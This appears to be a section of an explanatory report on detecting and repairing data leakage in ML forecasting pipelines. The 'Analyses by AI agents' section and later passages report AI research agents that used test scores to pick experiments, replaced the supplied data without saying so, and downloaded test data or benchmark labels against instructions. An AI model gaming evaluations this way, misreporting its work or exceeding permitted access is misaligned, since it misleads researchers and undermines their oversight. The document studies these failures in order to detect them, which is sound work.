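### How often reviewers found leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan call their count of 294 affected papers a lower bound. They did not draw a sample from each field, and most of the reviews they collected examined only the papers' text, not the code, so the count cannot be used to estimate an error rate. Princeton University's updated list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, included 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. Among reviews that state how many papers they examined, the affected share ranges from 15% to 100%, but reviewers may have looked hardest where they already suspected problems.

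In the one small field it covered, the civil war study found errors in four of the 12 papers with complete code and data, the same four that reported a clear win for complex models. In three of them, the leak came from gap filling. After correction, one paper's AUC lead over logistic regression fell from 0.14 to 0.01. Yet gap filling made almost no difference in Sharma's experiments, so an analyst can't dismiss a leak just because it was harmless elsewhere.

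*Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) examined 107,603 public notebooks (documents that combine code with its output) from GitHub repositories created in September 2021. A program that reads code without running it flagged possible leakage in 29.6% of them. The most common warning, in 18.5% of notebooks, was that the code scored models repeatedly on the same data and had no untouched test data left. The program also flagged preprocessing leaks in 12.3% and training data that overlapped with the evaluation data in 6.5%.

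The researchers labelled 100 of the notebooks by hand to check the program. Of its 41 warnings, 40 were correct, but it missed 19 of the 59 leaks. The 29.6% estimate is therefore probably too low, and it also excludes incorrectly split time series, which the program doesn't check for. Hand-checking was not reliable either, as the researchers initially mislabelled seven notebooks.

### Analyses by AI agents

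Those surveys mostly cover human-written code. Audits of AI agents are smaller and don't give a comparable rate, but they show what can go wrong.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two systems that carry out whole research projects, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The researchers found no training on test data in 20 runs of each system, but both systems let test scores influence which experiment they kept. To test this, the researchers gave each system five finished experiments and reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. The AI Scientist v2 then picked the experiment with the worst training and validation results in 49% of trials, compared with 0% with the original scores.

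Those systems ran on models from 2025 or earlier. More recently, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, found that their own agent had downloaded held-out test data against their instructions while developing a protein model. They also excluded a rival agent from the comparison because it had fetched the benchmark's labels from the internet. Neither case would have triggered an error message. *Beyond Execution* (2026) points out that an agent's script can run without errors and report plausible results while breaking the rules of the experiment.

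### Changing the future

The most direct check of the working rule is to change the future and see whether anything in the past changes with it. Let $A_t(D)$ be everything the pipeline has computed by the end of week $t$ from the data file $D$. Without a leak, any two files that agree up to week $t$ must give the same result:

$$D_{\le t} = D'_{\le t} \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; A_t(D) = A_t(D')$$

Fonseca (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference*, takes this condition from computer security, where secret inputs must not affect public outputs.

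The analyst runs the pipeline on the real file, replaces all sales after week $t$ with other numbers, and runs it again with the same random seeds. Holiday dates and scheduled promotions stay as they are, because the chain knows them in advance. If two runs on the unchanged file give identical results, any difference after the change reveals a leak. For the complete procedure of the previous section, the comparison looks like this:

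| Weeks with changed sales | Must stay identical | May change |
|---|---|---|
| 105–156 | number of epochs for each setting, scaling statistics and pooled models from weeks 1–104 | cluster labels, fallbacks, final choices |
| 118–156 | also the labels for each candidate number of clusters | fallbacks, final choices |
| 131–156 | all choices, labels and refitted parameters, and the forecast from week 130 | later forecasts, test score |
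| $t+1$ to 156 | the test forecast from week $t$ | forecasts from later weeks |

Some replacement numbers can fail to reveal a leak. Suppose the program fills gaps with a shop's median over all 156 weeks, and the shop's later sales are all above that median. Multiplying those sales by ten leaves the median unchanged, but replacing them with zeros would usually change it. The analyst should try both very high and very low values. Comparing the scores of all the candidates also helps, because test data can affect the scores without changing which candidate wins.

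Another check is to delete the later weeks, which makes a program that needs them crash. But if the program sets its split boundaries at fixed percentages of the file, shortening the file moves them, and the results change even without a leak.

Fonseca tried this kind of test on 33 leaks designed to evade detection, and it missed 18. Because the leaks were chosen to be hard to detect, this result does not estimate how many the test would miss in ordinary code. Some of the missed leaks appeared only at origins that the test had not sampled. If the chain checks three of its 23 test origins at random, it will miss a leak that affects only one origin 87% of the time. Other leaks had an effect only when a value crossed a threshold, and the values changed by the test did not cross it.

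The remaining leaks involved future values stored under an earlier date. If a supplier delivers sales as centred five-week averages, the figure for week 129 already includes sales from week 131. Changing the rows after week 130 doesn't alter that figure, so the test misses the leak unless the analyst changes the raw sales before any processing. For the same reason, the test misses revised figures and anything a pretrained forecaster has already learnt.

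A single pair of runs can prove that a leak exists, but no number of runs with identical results can rule one out. Fonseca proves that no program can certify every leak-free pipeline if when a figure becomes available may depend on the data. For pipelines where those times are fixed in advance, Fonseca built a checker that works from a formal description of the pipeline. It caught all 33 leaks but rejected 15 of 20 clean pipelines, including one that subtracted a future value from itself. To use it, the chain would have to describe its pipeline in the checker's language and state correctly when each figure arrives.

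### Running the pipeline on random walks

On artificial data, the analyst can know the best possible score in advance. On a random walk, it is the score of repeating the last value. If the weekly changes are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected absolute error of that forecast $h$ weeks ahead is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2h}{\pi}}$$

Over the chain's four-week horizon, this averages $1.23\sigma$.

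The analyst replaces the 400 sales series with 400 random walks of 156 weeks, keeps the gaps in the same places, and runs the whole pipeline. Without a leak, its test error should be no lower than the error from repeating the last known value. If the percentage difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of 10 points across independent walks, its average over 400 walks has a standard error of 0.5 points. A pipeline whose error is 2% lower on average then almost certainly has a leak.

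This test would have raised suspicion about Hewamalage and colleagues' leaky decomposition, which beat the last-value forecast on a random walk. But it can miss a leak in a pipeline that forecasts random walks badly. Without the leak, their decomposition had an error of 5.65, against 3.46 for the last-value forecast, so the test would have missed a weaker leak that lowered the error to 4.00.

Independent walks also can't reveal leaks between shops, such as a pooled model learning about a heatwave from other shops' later sales. To test for these leaks, the analyst can add a shared shock to all the walks each week; repeating the last value is still the best forecast. Artificial series can't reveal wrong dates or revisions in the real sales file.

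The same idea works for classification. Yang and colleagues generated 200 rows, each with 10,000 random numbers and a random label. They selected the 25 columns most closely related to the labels before splitting the rows, and the classifier reached an accuracy of 0.76, although no classifier can truly do better than about 0.5 on random labels.

Luo and colleagues set a ceiling on the score by reversing 20% or 30% of the labels, so even the correct rule would score only 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 nevertheless reported between 97% and 100% in four runs. It had replaced the supplied data with smaller or self-made data sets, rather than training on test data, and the finished papers did not always say so. A score above the ceiling shows that something is wrong, but the analyst has to read the code and logs to find the cause.

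### Running it on series from one process

To check the clustering, the analyst generates all 400 series from one process, for example $y_t = 0.6\,y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$, with separate shocks for each shop, so that there are no real groups to find. The analyst then runs the pipeline as usual on perhaps 50 such collections and compares the average test error of the systems it chooses with that of the pooled model.

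A clean pipeline should show no gain from clustering, and may show a small loss because each cluster model learns from fewer shops. A consistent gain suggests that test errors influenced the labels, the fallbacks or the number of clusters. The validation error may still be lower with clusters, since the pipeline used that error to choose among them, but this is ordinary selection bias and doesn't mean that test data leaked.

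The test is unlikely to detect a leak if the cluster models are nearly identical, as they tend to be when every series follows the same process. With seven equally good models and the standard deviation of 0.20 used earlier, assigning each shop to the model with the lowest test error produces an apparent gain of 9% if the models' errors have a correlation of 0.9, 2.7% at 0.99 and 0.9% at 0.999. Using fewer shops makes the models differ more, so a leak is easier to see.

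Before relying on a check that finds no leak, the analyst should introduce this leak on purpose by assigning shops according to their test error. If that produces no visible gain either, the check could not have detected the leak in the real pipeline.

False alarms are also possible. In the traffic study of Ma and colleagues, even random clusters beat the pooled model by about 7%, probably because of the additional fitting. The analyst should compare the chosen clusters with random clusters that have the same sizes and receive the same amount of training.

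### Switching one leak on and off

The analyst can measure the effect of a suspected leak by running two versions of the pipeline that differ only in that leak. Roth did this for many kinds of leak, keeping the data, folds and random seed the same in both versions. Choosing among model configurations by their test scores raised AUC by an average of 0.040, with an increase in 92% of the data sets. Keeping the best of ten random seeds raised it by an average of 0.045, and using test data for early stopping raised it by 0.008. Scaling and similar preprocessing on the full data never raised average AUC by more than 0.005. Nearly all of these data sets were tables without a time order, so the ranking of leaks may be different for sales series.

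For the chain, one version of the pipeline might calculate scaling means from weeks 1 to 130 and the other from weeks 1 to 156. Both forecast from the same origins, and the analyst subtracts their errors shop by shop. With a neural network, the comparison needs several seeds, because a difference between two single runs could be due to chance.

It's easy to change two things at once when testing a pipeline for leaks. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) criticises earlier audits of oversampling, which adds artificial examples of a rare class, for mixing the question of whether to oversample before or after the split with the question of which correction to use. Albelali and Ahmed's comparison had a similar flaw because its two versions forecast different days.

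One leak can also mask the effect of another. If centred smoothing already reveals next week's sales, removing a leaky mean will barely change the forecast error. It is better to start from the cleanest version available and add one leak at a time. Even then, a difference near zero shows only that the leak had little effect in the period tested. A full-sample mean could matter much more in a year when sales jump.

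Each comparison also gives the analyst another look at the test errors. The chain can avoid this by shifting the whole exercise back 26 weeks, so that weeks 105 to 130 serve as the test period and weeks 131 to 156 remain unexamined.

### Reading the code

Yang and colleagues' program tracks each data set through the code. It distinguishes operations that handle each row separately, such as replacing missing values with zero, from those that combine rows, such as calculating a mean. If a combined result includes rows from the test data and is then used in training, the program warns the analyst. This catches a scaler fitted before the split. To catch repeated testing, the program treats data that the code uses for evaluation more than once as validation data, and warns if no other test data remain.

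Such leaks are hard to spot by eye. In the flagged notebooks, an average of 293 lines separated the source of a preprocessing leak from the training step. Standard tools can bundle preprocessing with the model so that the preprocessing is fitted only on training data, but 18.1% of the notebooks that used these tools still had a preprocessing leak, often because the analyst had left some steps outside the bundle. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025) builds on the same analysis to show warnings and suggest corrections in a code editor.

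Code analysis doesn't reveal what the numbers mean. It can't distinguish a sales file with revised figures from the original, or a wrong date from a correct one. It treats an average of the past five weeks and a centred average alike, as operations that combine rows, although only the centred one uses future data. It also can't detect that the analyst ran a cell 20 times and kept the best result, or remembered from an earlier project that five clusters worked well last autumn.

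An AI auditor can also read logs and documentation. Luo and colleagues tested one on projects, half of which contained a leak; the researchers had planted most of the leaks. From the final paper alone, the auditor was right about leakage in 45.5% of cases, no better than guessing. With the code and logs, it was right in 80%, catching 83% of the leaks and wrongly flagging 22% of the clean projects. At those rates, if 30 of 100 pipelines had leaks, it would give about 25 correct warnings and 15 false ones.

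Newer auditors have limits too. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had one such auditor read short programs eight times each, looking for any kind of fault. It flagged 30.0% of the faulty programs and 16.0% of the correct ones. Three groups of auditors all missed the same 57 faulty programs. Two AI models that later rated these programs agreed that, for 44 of them, the written task had not specified the correct behaviour. An auditor will therefore probably do better if the chain gives it the table of which weeks may influence which quantity.

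Some developers build the check into the system that writes the code. *MLE-STAR* (2025) describes an agent that extracts the data preparation code from each script, checks it for leaks and corrects it before running the script. That check would miss leaks elsewhere, such as choosing the number of clusters by test error. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) argues that language models now write pipelines faster than people can review them, so the software should reject leaky steps at run time.

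### What the errors alone can show

A very low error, or a test error below the validation error, is a reason to run these tests but is not in itself evidence of a leak. Sales may have been easy to forecast. Suppose the chain's system has a validation error of 0.96 and a test error of 0.80. If repeating the last value gives errors of 1.20 and 1.00 in the same two periods, the system's error is 20% lower in both, and the test period was probably just easier to forecast.

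A gap of zero is also inconclusive. If the test period is 20% harder to forecast and a leak lowers the test error by 17%, the two effects nearly cancel. Comparing the system with the simple method helps here too, because the simple method's error would rise by about 20% while the system's stayed the same. But the system may just lose less accuracy in difficult periods, so the analyst still needs to test for a leak.

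Small samples can produce gaps between validation and test scores by chance. Kapoor and Narayanan examined a model of civil war onset whose test data contained only 11 outbreaks. Its AUC was 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.95, so a validation AUC of 0.75 or 0.92 would have been compatible with the test result. The chain's score is also less certain than one would expect from 36,800 errors, because they all come from a single half-year.

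### Repairing a leak

After finding a leak, the analyst corrects the first affected step and reruns everything that depends on it:

| Leak | Rerun from |
|---|---|
| Revised or misdated sales figures | the reconstruction of the data file |
| Scaling means from all 156 weeks | preprocessing |
| Cluster labels based on test-period trends | clustering, including the choice of settings and fallbacks |
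| Number of epochs chosen on test data during the refit | the refit |
| Clipped test targets | the calculation of the score |

Repairing a leak requires correcting the faulty numbers and redoing any choices based on them. If leaky labels made five clusters look best, correcting the labels but keeping five clusters would preserve a choice that depended on test data. After the repair, the analyst should repeat the tests, because the first leak may have hidden another.

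Saved versions make it easier to find the right point to restart from after a leak. Queen and colleagues traced their agent's download of test data to one round of its work, restored the version from the end of round 5 and resumed at round 6. They also blocked the relevant web addresses, and later audits found no further access to test data. Restoring an earlier version should also remove anything the agent had noted about the test data, whereas the chain's analyst can't forget the errors from weeks 131 to 156.

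Those weeks therefore become validation data, as they do after any choice based on test errors, and the chain needs weeks 157 to 182 for a new test. But if the fault was only in the score, such as clipped targets, and nobody changed the system after seeing the wrong score, the corrected score is still a valid test score. Otherwise, a chain that can't wait half a year may publish the corrected score for the old period, labelled as a validation score.

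The final report should describe the leak and give the original, corrected and new test scores. Suppose these scores are 0.80, 0.97 and 0.99. The first two come from the same weeks, so the difference of 0.17 is how much the leak and the choices it influenced lowered the reported error. The further increase of 0.02 could come from remaining selection bias or from the change of season, since the new test runs from January to June.
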